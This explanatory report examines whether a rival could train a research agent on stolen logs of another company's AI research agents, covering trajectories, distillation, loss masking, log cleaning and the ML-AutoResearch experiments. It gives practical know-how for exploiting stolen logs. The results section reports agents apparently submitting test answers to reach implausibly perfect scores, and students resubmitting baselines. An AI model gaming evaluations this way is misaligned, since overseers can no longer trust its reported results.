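# Training a Rival Model on Stolen Logs of AI Research Agents

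## What research-agent logs are and why a rival might want them

A research agent is a language model that works on a research task over many steps, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use agents for a large and fast-growing part of their own AI research. Software can save each run in a log that contains the task, the text the model wrote while reasoning, every command it issued and everything that came back. A company that uses agents heavily can therefore build up a long record of how its AI does research, and a rival that stole the logs could train its own model on them. Whether that model would be any good at research depends on what the logs contain and on how well one model learns from examples of another's work.

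### One run, step by step

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public program, shows the pattern. It gives an AI agent the code for training a small language model on a single graphics processor and lets the agent experiment overnight. The agent may edit only the training script. It reads the script, chooses a change, such as a different batch size or network design, makes the edit and starts a training run, which stops after five minutes. Then it reads the score, validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the new model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and goes on to the next idea. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. Because every run lasts equally long, the agent can compare their scores whatever it changed.

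A single improvement can be small. In *AutoScientists* (2026), which set teams of agents to work on the same kind of task, one agent changed a setting called "short_window_ratio" from 1/4 to 1/8. The five-minute training run then completed 2.2% more steps, and its score of 0.98013 was 0.00042 better than the previous best. A second run with a different random seed confirmed the gain. The agents ran 75 experiments and accepted seven improvements, and a complete log would also include the other 68 experiments.

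The ordered record of one such run is a *trajectory*, and "log" here means a stored collection of trajectories. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, give a precise definition. They write a trajectory as

τ = (o₀, h₁, a₁, o₁, h₂, a₂, o₂, …)

where each *o* is something the agent observes (the contents of a file, the output of a command, a score), each *h* is the reasoning it writes next, and each *a* is the action it then takes. An action may inspect or edit a file, run a command or submit a solution for scoring. The agent may submit several times, and the best submission sets the score of the whole trajectory, so a run that ends well can contain a good many bad attempts.

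The *h* terms are the part an outsider would not see without the logs. In one logged step from *AlphaLab* (2026), another system of research agents, the agent was looking for the best shape for a small language model. After twelve layers did better than sixteen, it wrote, "if 12L beat 16L, does 10L beat 12L?" It then calculated that ten layers of width 752 would have about 98.15 million parameters, just under the limit of 100 million, and wrote the code.

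The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and passes the results back to it. The *environment* consists of the task, the files, the data, the computing resources and the program that scores the result. In Karpathy's setup, the harness is whichever coding tool the user starts in the project folder, and the environment includes the training script, the data, the graphics processor and the five-minute test.

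### Training one model on another's work

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing model further to predict chosen example text. When the examples are trajectories, the model learns to produce the reasoning and the action that the original agent produced at each point in the run. The model that made the examples is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on them is the *student*. They can come from different companies. Cai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the teacher, and their students were small Qwen3 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download for free.

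*Distillation* means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Companies often do it openly, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses its title phrase for covertly training on a model's outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. The brief deals mainly with outputs that a rival collects by querying the model. It lists agentic coding among the common targets and says that people who target it want "full-task solving behavior" as well as reasoning ability. Research-agent logs record that kind of behaviour at length.

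The same brief singles out *reasoning traces*, the full intermediate text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Providers usually hide these from users and may show a shortened *reasoning summary* instead, because the full trace is good training material. An internal log might contain the full trace, which is one reason to consider log theft separately from querying a public model.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from its own attempts rather than from a teacher. A scoring program grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The developer needs working environments to run the attempts in, and a log is only a record of what happened in one.

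### Facts and skill

A stolen log can give a rival two things that are easy to confuse, facts and skill. The facts are which method worked and with which settings. Skill is the ability to choose, run, debug and interpret experiments on a new problem.

Karpathy's own use of the program illustrates the difference between facts and skill. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists some of them: one normalisation step lacked a scaling factor, one set of embeddings had no regularisation, an attention window was set too conservatively, and several optimizer settings were off. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. These are facts that anyone who reads the list can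 apply to the same code without training a model on the logs. The skill is whatever enabled the agent to find 20 useful changes in code that an expert had already tuned, and discard some 680 others.

The focus here is on skill rather than facts, because skill would be worth more to a rival if it transferred. Facts about training recipes go out of date and often apply only to a particular setup. Karpathy warns that the program finds the best model for one's own hardware within the five-minute limit, so results from different machines are not comparable. Some of the facts in a log are also public knowledge. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved three public training recipes, partly by applying known techniques. The company that lost the log also continues its research, so its best settings from October describe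 a model that it will soon replace. A student that had acquired the skill could find next year's settings as well, on the rival's own hardware and for the rival's own models.

The facts are still valuable. In Karpathy's case, all the improvements found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one, and a rival that learned of a single important training advance from a log could use it at once. Facts are a safer gain for the rival than the skill, which is valuable only if it transfers.

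Logs may also teach skill better than the material a rival can already get lawfully, because they include the failed experiments, debugging and intermediate reasoning that finished papers and code leave out. Cai and colleagues point out this gap and argue that agents trained on finished papers and code struggle to turn knowledge into multi-step problem solving.

Facts and skill are hard to separate in a trained student model. Suppose a student trains on thousands of runs in which narrower attention windows helped, then proposes a narrower window and scores well. It may have learned how to look for improvements, or it may have memorized this one. Only tests on problems unlike those in the logs can distinguish the two, so the choice of test problems matters as much as the size of any reported gain.

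### How much of this material exists

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing research inside an AI company. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. As recently as May, the ratio had been below one.

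OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate a change in ability, because researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, which could explain some of the rise.

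The supply of logs depends more on how much researchers use agents than on how often the agents succeed. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median therefore doubled twice in about two months, which agrees with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. However, the median rose by only 62% from September to October, and some of the growth may come from a move to more expensive models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports long running times, with an average of 5.7 agent-workdays, or about 45 hours of agent activity, per researcher per day. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four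 agents running at once.

OpenAI has almost certainly kept some records of its agents' sessions. It sorted the agents' output by type of research activity and used another AI agent to judge whether past tasks had succeeded, and both would have been very hard to do without such records. Its figures don't show how complete the records are or how long OpenAI keeps them.

Other companies besides OpenAI probably do this too. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate is based partly on Claude's own ratings, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

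### Four conditions for a real threat

A rival can gain research skill from stolen logs, however many it has, only if the logs contain that skill, training extracts it, the model being trained has the capacity to learn it, and the rival can use it.

OpenAI's figures give mixed evidence on whether the logs contain the skill. They leave little doubt that the company's agents write a lot of research code and do a lot of troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. But in September high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment, but they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights behind the training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the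 earlier GPT-6 Astra. So the logs of late 2026 may contain more research judgment than those from the start of the year.

Over the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A log can preserve such a correction, but a student model that learns to reproduce the agent's side of the log learns how to respond to a good correction, not necessarily when to make one.

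Even if the logs contain the skill, a student model trained on them may not learn it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to write what the teacher wrote. The student could get quite good at this by picking up the teacher's habits, such as the order in which it opens files or the way it phrases a hypothesis, and still choose poor experiments on an unfamiliar problem. The Frontier Model Forum lists the number of examples and the computing power available for training among the factors that determine what a student can do.

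The student's capacity also limits what it can learn from the logs. An agent's decision to try ten layers after twelve is easy to follow, but a hard debugging step may depend on knowledge that the teacher never writes down. A weaker student can learn to reproduce that step in the same run without being able to work out the equivalent step in another. A rival whose model is nearly as strong as the teacher would have less trouble with this, but would also have less to gain from the logs.

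Finally, the rival has to use the student for research, and the results depend on more than the model. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared harnesses on a task in which agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro devised roughly six times as many side experiments per training run under the Prime Agent harness as under Anthropic's Claude Code. The suggested explanation is that DeepSeek's own harness runs code in a similar way to Prime Agent, so the model had probably trained on that way of working. A student trained on stolen logs might likewise work less well without the victim's harness, which the thief may not have. Results also depend on how a system organises its search. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied the rules by which agents choose which solution to work on next and the kinds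 of change they can make to it. Their best combination raised the rate of medal-winning results on a set of machine learning competitions from 39.6% to 47.7%. The rival would also need enough computing power to run the experiments its new agent proposed, and OpenAI says compute still limits its own research.

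## How a logged run becomes a training example

Developers have been training models on agents' logs for several years. In 2023 two projects, AgentTuning and FireAct, fine-tuned small models on runs by OpenAI's GPT-4, and *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) calls the method "a settled recipe". A rival with stolen logs could follow published instructions for most of the work. The most detailed instructions come from teams whose agents search the web or fix software bugs. They should need few changes for agents that run machine learning experiments, because the logs have the same parts.

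### Writing the run as a sequence

In an invented run in the style of Karpathy's program, the first observation (o₀) is the task of improving the score by editing the training script. The agent writes that it should look at the current settings (its reasoning, h₁) and opens the script (its action, a₁). The harness returns the file's contents (o₁). The agent then reasons that a network with fewer layers would complete more training steps in five minutes (h₂), so it reduces the number of layers from 12 to 10 and starts a training run (a₂). The output (o₂) ends with a better score. The agent notes the improvement (h₃) and saves the change (a₃).

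*MiroThinker* (2025) and its successor, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), both from MiroMind, which builds open-source agents for web research, describe how to turn such a run into training data by formatting it as a conversation. The task and tool outputs become the user's turns, and the reasoning and tool calls become the assistant's, so the rest of the process is the same as fine-tuning a chatbot on example dialogues. Training doesn't rerun the tool calls. The student reads the recorded output in o₂ as if the experiment had just finished. A rival could therefore train on logs of expensive experiments without paying to run them or having the victim's environment.

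### The imitation objective

At each step, the student reads everything in the run so far and assigns a probability to the reasoning and action that the teacher wrote next. Training adjusts the student to raise these probabilities. Formally, it minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(hₜ, aₜ | o₀, h₁, a₁, o₁, …, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

L is the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce. θ stands for the student's parameters, the billions of numbers in the model that training can change. Σₜ means a sum over the steps of the run, indexed by t. p_θ(… | …) is the probability that the student with parameters θ gives to the text before the bar, given the text after it. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or greater. A step adds nothing to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 1, and it adds more as that probability falls, with a very large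 loss near zero. When the training set contains many runs, the trainers average the loss over all of them.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole step is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the teacher's action is three tokens long and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The second token contributes most because the student gave it the lowest probability. If training raised that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the total would fall to 1.61.

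### Why trainers mask the tool outputs

The tool's reply is part of the same token sequence, so a careless trainer could count it in the loss too. Suppose the reply to the three-token action is a single token, one digit of a score, and the student had given it a probability of 0.01. That token would add 4.61 and bring the total loss to 6.91, so two thirds of the loss would come from a digit that the environment produced. Trainers avoid this by *masking* the tool output, which means multiplying its loss by zero. The total then stays at 2.30, and the average loss per token is that total divided by three rather than four.

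The student still sees the masked digit and can use it to predict everything the teacher writes afterwards. If the reply had been an error message, for example, a good student would give a higher probability to a debugging command. Masking is meant to teach the student to act on results rather than recite them. *AgentMath* (2025), which trained models to solve mathematics problems with code, masked the code's output so that the student would not memorise it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) applied the same rule in reinforcement learning with databases, where an unmasked loss would have rewarded the model for memorising rows. An agent at work does not need to write tool outputs, because the harness supplies them. A student that had learned to write them might invent a score instead of waiting for one.

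It is easy to get the mask wrong without noticing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that a wrong mask "quietly poisons everything". It recommends building the mask piece by piece along with the trajectory, then having the software check it. Trainers usually mask the instructions as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model may otherwise memorise prompts rather than learn to respond to them.

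In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested whether masking is the best choice. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 command-line runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. Tool outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model with these outputs masked and another with the outputs given full weight. Immediately after fine-tuning, the unmasked versions had no advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the smaller model succeeded in 4.5% of attempts with masking and 4.4% without, and the larger model in 9.2% with masking and 7.9% without.

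The results changed after both versions went through the same reinforcement learning. The smaller unmasked model now succeeded in 7.2% of attempts, against 5.6% for the masked one. The larger unmasked model still succeeded less often on single attempts, at 11.0% against 12.3%, but given 16 attempts at each task, it solved 27.0% of tasks at least once, against 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a student model can predict a terminal's reply only if it has learned something about what the command does. Masked training had made the student worse at predicting replies than it was before fine-tuning.

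These differences are a few points on 89 tasks, so they don't overturn the convention. They could matter more for research logs, though, because guessing how an experiment will turn out is a large part of choosing a good one. A rival that intended to stop after fine-tuning would have little reason to drop the mask.

### Cleaning the logs

The objective gives a teacher's mistakes the same weight as its best ideas, so developers clean the logs first. MiroMind generated its trajectories with several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1, and still found a lot of noise in them. The models repeated themselves within and across responses. They wrote tool calls with the wrong name or with arguments the software could not read, called tools that did not exist, and sometimes did not retry after an error. MiroMind used fixed rules to remove or repair these problems.

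Other teams have similar rules. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a small open model for mathematics and web research, collected 20,217 research trajectories and threw out those with invalid arguments, damaged tool outputs, or a tool call without a matching result. Its software repaired a record automatically only if it was clear which result belonged to which call. This is a sensible precaution for research logs, where an agent may have several experiments running at once. If the log attached the wrong score to an experiment, the student would learn to respond to a good result as if it were bad.

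It is harder to decide what to do with failed runs, and many teams discard them. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 107,000 bug-fixing runs, including about 32,500 that had failed. They showed each failed run and its test result to the model that had produced it, and asked that model to estimate how likely success had been at various points. They then kept the stretches where the estimate was rising, typically about two steps long, in which the agent had made progress such as finding the right file. They masked the agent's other actions, so the student could read the whole history before each stretch but learned only from the stretch itself.

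Research is harder to judge than a bug fix, which either passes its tests or doesn't, because a well-chosen experiment often produces no improvement. In Karpathy's two-day run, a filter that kept only the 20 useful changes would discard nearly all the evidence of how the agent searched. Removing every run that contains an error message would be even worse, because it would remove the debugging.

### Runs that do not fit

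A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context window*, and training on long sequences takes a lot of compute. Peng and colleagues' runs averaged 47.5 turns and about 21,000 tokens, and they dropped runs over 64,000 tokens. The ZGCM-1 team trained one version of its model on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens and another on sequences of up to 262,144. A research agent's run could easily exceed even the larger limit if it lasts many hours and includes long training logs.

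Harnesses already deal with this problem while an agent is running. MiroMind's harness keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the five most recent tool outputs, and it shortens very long outputs and marks them as shortened. This lets an agent with a context window of about 256,000 tokens make up to 600 tool calls in one task.

Anyone training on the logs therefore has to know what the teacher could see at each step, which may be less than the log contains. If an example includes an old output that the harness had already removed from the teacher's context, the student learns to make the decision with information the teacher lacked. Leaving out something the teacher did see is probably more harmful. A rival with a shorter context window might cut the line of output that prompted the teacher's next experiment, and the student would then learn to propose that experiment for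 no visible reason.

Trainers can also divide a run into separate examples, one for each step. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, turned 576 successful coding runs into 36,259 examples, or about 63 per run. In an earlier stage of training, MiroMind picks a single step, has it rewritten to a higher standard, and computes the loss on that step alone. It sometimes replaces the earlier history with a summary, which makes very long runs usable, provided the summary contains whatever the decision at that step depended on.

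### Runs with several agents

Another way to save context is to delegate. In Lan, Chen and colleagues' *SearchSwarm* (2026), a main agent researches a difficult question by giving parts of it to sub-agents. It writes each sub-agent a brief that covers the task, why it matters, what is already known and what has been ruled out. The sub-agent starts with only this brief, does its own searches and returns a report with sources to the main agent, which never sees the searches.

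One job therefore produces several trajectories, which the trainer has to keep separate. The main agent writes the brief, so the brief counts in the loss for the main agent's run, but in the sub-agent's run it is the task and only provides context. The sub-agent's run trains the student to write the report, which the main agent's run masks like any other tool output. If the trainer merged everything chronologically, the main agent's context would include searches it never saw.

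Lan and colleagues collected runs in two ways. In some, one model served as both main agent and sub-agent, and they kept the runs from both roles. In others, they paired a strong main agent with a weaker sub-agent and kept only the main agent's runs, expecting that unreliable reports would force it to plan more carefully and check more. They kept a main agent's run only if its final answer was correct, and a sub-agent's run only if the main run had succeeded. They also removed runs with repeated identical tool calls or invented sources. When a run approached its limit, 128,000 tokens for the main agent and 64,000 for a sub-agent, the harness prompted the model to answer at once. They kept these runs too, because the student model would get the same instruction in use.

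Before the training, the base model never called a sub-agent, even in a harness that encouraged it to. Afterwards, delegation made up between 43% and more than 70% of the main agent's tool calls, depending on the test. A rival with logs from teams of research agents could probably teach its model to delegate in the same way, but the logs would need to show which agent wrote what and what each one could see.

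### Translating between harnesses

The teacher writes its actions for a particular set of tools. In the invented run, the agent might have changed the number of layers with an editing tool. If the rival's harness has only a command line, the trainer has to rewrite that edit as a command and change the tool's reply to match. A call to an internal tool, such as one that manages the victim's computing cluster, may have no equivalent in the rival's harness.

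*Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) made this translation more systematic by defining a common format in which every action is a tool call, a piece of code or a message, and every observation is text or a web page. Each dataset needs one converter into the format and each harness needs one out of it, so 13 datasets and three harnesses required 16 converters instead of 39. Automatic checks then looked for badly formed tool calls and conversations that did not end properly. The resulting collection has 1.3 million trajectories, so different formats are a nuisance rather than a serious barrier.

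Skipping the translation can hurt a model's performance in other harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned on runs from OpenHands, a widely used open-source coding harness. On a benchmark of 500 real software issues, fine-tuning raised the share it solved from 29.0% to 52.6% in OpenHands and from 23.2% to 44.2% in Claude Code, but lowered it from 18.4% to 8.4% in a third harness, OpenCode. The drop in OpenCode is weak evidence about the model's skill, because the harness could not read the format in which the model wrote its tool calls, and most runs contained no usable action.

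A more ordinary mismatch does less harm. In one test in *SKT* (2026), training on runs from a different harness raised a small Qwen model's score from 5.80 to 11.60, while runs from the matching harness raised it to 15.79, so the mismatched logs gave 58% of the benefit. Mixing logs from several harnesses may help, as the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found in its developer's internal tests. But Thangarajah and colleagues also tested a model with such mixed training, and its score still fell from about 50% in two harnesses to 26.2% and 15.6% in two others. A thief with logs from a single company would have to translate them carefully or build a harness much like the victim's.

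### What the objective rewards

The loss contains no term for the quality of the research, however well the rival prepares the logs. In the invented run, the better score appears only in o₂, which the trainer masks. If a network with nine layers would have done better still, a student that gives nine a high probability has a higher loss, because the teacher wrote ten. The choice of ten is also only one of perhaps several hundred equally weighted tokens in that step, most of them routine code, so a student can imitate the teacher well and still choose poor experiments.

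Averaged over many runs, the loss is the unpredictability of the teacher's own choices plus the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Training can shrink only the gap. The best possible student by this measure would behave just as the teacher did in every situation recorded in the logs, but the measure does not cover other situations. If the student tries nine layers and gets an error that the teacher never encountered, it has no example to follow, and over a long run such departures can build up.

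The quality of the results can still influence training through the choice of runs. If a rival keeps only the runs with the best scores, the student learns to imitate the teacher's best work and may do better than the teacher's average. But the training still pushes it only towards things the teacher did at least some of the time. Someone would have to run a better experiment that the teacher never tried before training could reward it.

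## Experiments that trained models on machine learning research runs

*ML-AutoResearch* is the closest public test of what a rival could gain from research logs. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on thousands of runs by GPT-5. The fine-tuned models became better at machine learning tasks, mostly because they finished more of them. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) later got a larger gain in *MLExpert* from only 636 runs, using a larger model and much longer tasks.

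### Where the runs came from

Cai and colleagues had no large collection of research runs to train on, so they used GPT-5 both to invent tasks and to work on them. GPT-5 first listed 1,000 topics in machine learning, such as spotting anomalies in tables of data. For each topic, it described a task and proposed a dataset, and the software looked for a match on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. This step removed 86 topics. GPT-5 then wrote a scoring program and starter code containing a simple working solution, the *baseline*, for an agent to improve.

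In one of these tasks, the agent must build a system that answers questions by combining facts from several paragraphs and lists the sentences it relied on. The baseline just cites the first sentence of each of the first two paragraphs and scores 0.022 out of 1. GPT-5 was told to keep baselines simple and "leave room for the agent to improve it", so beating one is not necessarily much of an achievement.

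Many of the tasks did not work at first. Cai and colleagues checked each task by having GPT-5 attempt it once. If the attempt ended in an error, GPT-5 either repaired the code using the error message or wrote new code from scratch, and then tried again. They kept the 555 tasks that worked and discarded the other 359.

They then ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each task and collected about 34,000 runs. GPT-5 beat the baseline consistently on 175 tasks and some of the time on another 185. It never beat the baseline on the remaining 195, and on 72 of those it produced no valid solution. They kept about 17,000 runs after filtering for good scores and removing anything longer than 32,768 tokens. A filter that requires an improvement over the baseline keeps nothing from the 195 tasks where GPT-5 never made one, so the students would have trained on few examples of work at the edge of the teacher's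 ability.

Each step in these runs consists of a short "discussion" of the plan and one shell command. The students therefore learned from GPT-5's written discussions, not from its full reasoning trace, which an internal log might contain.

### The MLGym score

The main test was MLGym, a benchmark of 13 tasks in which an agent gets a baseline and a limited number of steps to improve on it. Some tasks are standard machine learning, such as classifying images, predicting house prices or training a small language model. In others, the agent must train a program that plays a simple video game, speed up a solver for logic puzzles, or write a strategy that beats a given opponent in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma.

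These tasks use different units, so MLGym combines them by comparing each model with the best one. For each task, it computes

r = best score by any model in the comparison / this model's score

and turns the fraction over if a lower score is better. The best model therefore has r = 1, and a model that does half as well has r = 2. MLGym then computes ρ(τ), the share of tasks on which log₁₀ r is no more than a threshold τ. The final score, AUP, is the area under this curve, up to the threshold at which every model in the comparison has reached 100% of tasks.

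Suppose there are two tasks, and a model ties for the best score on one and gets half the best score on the other. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, ρ is 0.5 for thresholds below 0.30 and 1 above that. If the area is measured from τ = 0 to τ = 1, the AUP is 0.5 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70 = 0.85. A model with the best score on both tasks would have an AUP of 1.

A 9% rise in AUP does not mean that the agent solved 9% more tasks or did 9% better research. AUP also depends on which other models are in the comparison, so it is only safe to compare AUPs from the same comparison. Cai and colleagues give the untuned 14-billion-parameter model an AUP of 0.929 in one comparison and 1.082 in another, although its scores on the individual tasks are almost identical.

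### Results

Cai and colleagues tested each model three times with different random seeds. The table gives the means and standard deviations on MLGym and a second benchmark, MLAgentBench, where a task score of 0 means no success.

| Student | MLGym before | MLGym after | Gain | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.911 ± 0.010 | 0.963 ± 0.024 | 5.7% | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.101 ± 0.100 |
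| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.892 ± 0.037 | 0.973 ± 0.066 | 9.1% | 0.044 ± 0.077 | 0.215 ± 0.212 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.929 ± 0.020 | 0.984 ± 0.036 | 5.9% | 0.126 ± 0.127 | 0.420 ± 0.193 |

All six comparisons favour the fine-tuned model, so the improvement is probably real. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because there were only three tests per model and the 8-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.081 on MLGym is not much more than the standard deviation of its score after training.

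The gain also shrank as the measurements became more careful. The first version of *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling*, from March 2026, reported improvements of 9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 8-billion one, while the current version reports 5.7% and 9.1%. Cai and colleagues also repeated the training with three seeds for each of the two larger students and tested each resulting model three times. The average gain was 4.4% for the 8-billion model and 4.0% for the 14-billion one, so the models in the table may have come from slightly lucky training runs.

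### Finishing more often

The task-by-task results explain the improvement better than the AUP does. Each model attempted each of the 13 tasks three times, so it could produce at most 39 valid results. Fine-tuning raised the number of valid results from 21 to 38 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29 to 38 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model never produced a valid result on the video game or on either image classification task.

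Training helped less reliably on tasks a model could already finish. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model produced valid results in all three tests on eight tasks. After training, its average result improved on five of these and got worse on three. Its game-playing program's score fell from 48.1 to 39.8, its logic solver slowed from 11.6 to 12.9 seconds, and it did worse in a game about dividing troops between battlefields. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 0.834 to 0.537.

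A valid result may not improve on the baseline. The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored exactly 0.880 on house prices in all three tests, as did several other fine-tuned students in the study's side experiments. Different models are unlikely to reach the same score independently, so they probably submitted the baseline's own predictions.

Fine-tuning changed how the models failed. Untuned models mostly got stuck in *editing loops*, repeating ineffective changes to the code until they ran out of steps. The fine-tuned students usually escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting a result in the wrong format. GPT-5 and GPT-4o more often failed by scoring below the baseline. Cai and colleagues see this as a lack of "exploratory creativity" that their students overcame. The evidence for that is thin, because the breakdown covers only failed runs, and a student can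 avoid scoring below the baseline by submitting it unchanged.

### Some scores are too good

Several of the fine-tuned students' scores are implausibly high. On CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a program sorts small photographs into ten classes, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models each averaged 0.667 over two valid results and one invalid result that counted as zero. To reach that average, both valid results must have had an accuracy of essentially 100%. Several accuracies in the side experiments are also listed as 1.0000. Even good image classifiers make some mistakes on CIFAR-10, and an agent with a small budget and a weak baseline is unlikely to build a perfect one.

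The image captioning results show the same pattern. The score measures how closely the program's captions match captions written by people, and a score of 1 would mean that the program reproduced the human captions word for word. The two larger untuned models averaged about 0.3. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.760, with a spread consistent with two scores of 1 and one of 0.28.

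The most likely explanation is that the agents found the test answers and submitted them. Cai and colleagues do not discuss these scores, and none of the untuned Qwen3 models has similar ones. If GPT-5 sometimes did this in the training runs, a filter that selects for high scores would have favoured those runs, and the students could have learned to do it from them. Someone training on stolen logs would have the same problem, and would have to read the highest-scoring runs to check whether the agents had submitted the test answers.

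Most of the improvement in finishing tasks remains when the suspicious results are excluded. Without both image classification tasks and the captioning task, the 8-billion-parameter model's valid results still rise from 18 of 30 to 30 of 30, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 25 to 30. This is fairly good evidence that training made the students better at completing experiments, but the evidence that they designed better ones is weak.

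### Tests outside MLGym

The training runs used the same kind of harness as MLGym, so some of the gain on MLGym could come from familiarity with its commands. MLAgentBench has different code, goals and scoring programs. Its tasks include judging whether film reviews are positive, sorting scientific papers by subject and making a slow program faster.

The 14-billion-parameter model improved most on this benchmark, from 0.126 to 0.420, and it did better after training with every seed. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores were erratic, at 0.425, 0.219 and 0.000. The increases look dramatic because the starting scores were low; as on MLGym, the untuned models mostly failed to complete the tasks. The gains still suggest that what the students had learned was not specific to one harness.

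In a third test, called AutoResearch, the agent gets the training script for a small language model and looks for settings that lower the model's validation bits per byte, the same score used in Karpathy's program. Cai and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models did about 5% better than the baselines and found better settings on their first attempt. They present the result in a chart and don't report how much it varied.

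This is weaker evidence of research skill than it might seem. In the AutoScientists example, a confirmed improvement on a similar task was about 0.04%, so a gain of 5% probably means that the starting settings were poor. A good first attempt is also little evidence that the student can learn from experiments, because it hasn't run any yet. It could have remembered from GPT-5's runs which settings tend to work for small models, which would be factual knowledge rather than skill.

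Cai and colleagues checked whether the training tasks resembled the test tasks. The descriptions of the training tasks shared no sequence of eight words with those of the test tasks. They also used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was below 0.30. Only six of the 555 training tasks scored above 0.60 against any test task, and none scored above 0.70. Runs from those six tasks made up less than 0.9% of the training data.

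The check covered task names and descriptions but not datasets, so it rules out copied tasks but not shared data. The prompt that asked GPT-5 to propose tasks gave CIFAR-10 and IMDb, a collection of film reviews, as example datasets, and both appear in the test benchmarks. Some students may therefore have trained on runs that used the same data as a benchmark task for a differently worded task.

### How much the teacher and the filter mattered

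Cai and colleagues tested whether the gain depended on GPT-5 by having Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, attempt the same 555 tasks. Of its 6,000 runs, 2,100 passed the filter. The 8-billion-parameter student trained on these runs improved by 3.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter student by 3.2%. The standard deviations were more than ten times the gains, although most of that variation affected the trained and untuned models alike. On each of the three seeds, the 14-billion model improved slightly, while the 8-billion model improved on one, stayed level on another and got worse on the third.

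If the effect is real, stolen logs are less valuable to a rival, because it could get whatever part of the benefit a mediocre teacher can provide by running an open model on its own tasks. The experiment can't show how much more GPT-5's runs helped, because there were eight times as many of them and GPT-5 designed the tasks for both sets of runs.

Adding runs from a newer teacher also seemed to help. When Cai and colleagues mixed GPT-5.4 runs into the 14-billion-parameter model's training data, its AUP was 7.0% above the untuned model's, compared with 1.8% for the original training data. These figures come from the best run with a single seed, and the new data was larger and came from a stronger model, so either could explain the difference.

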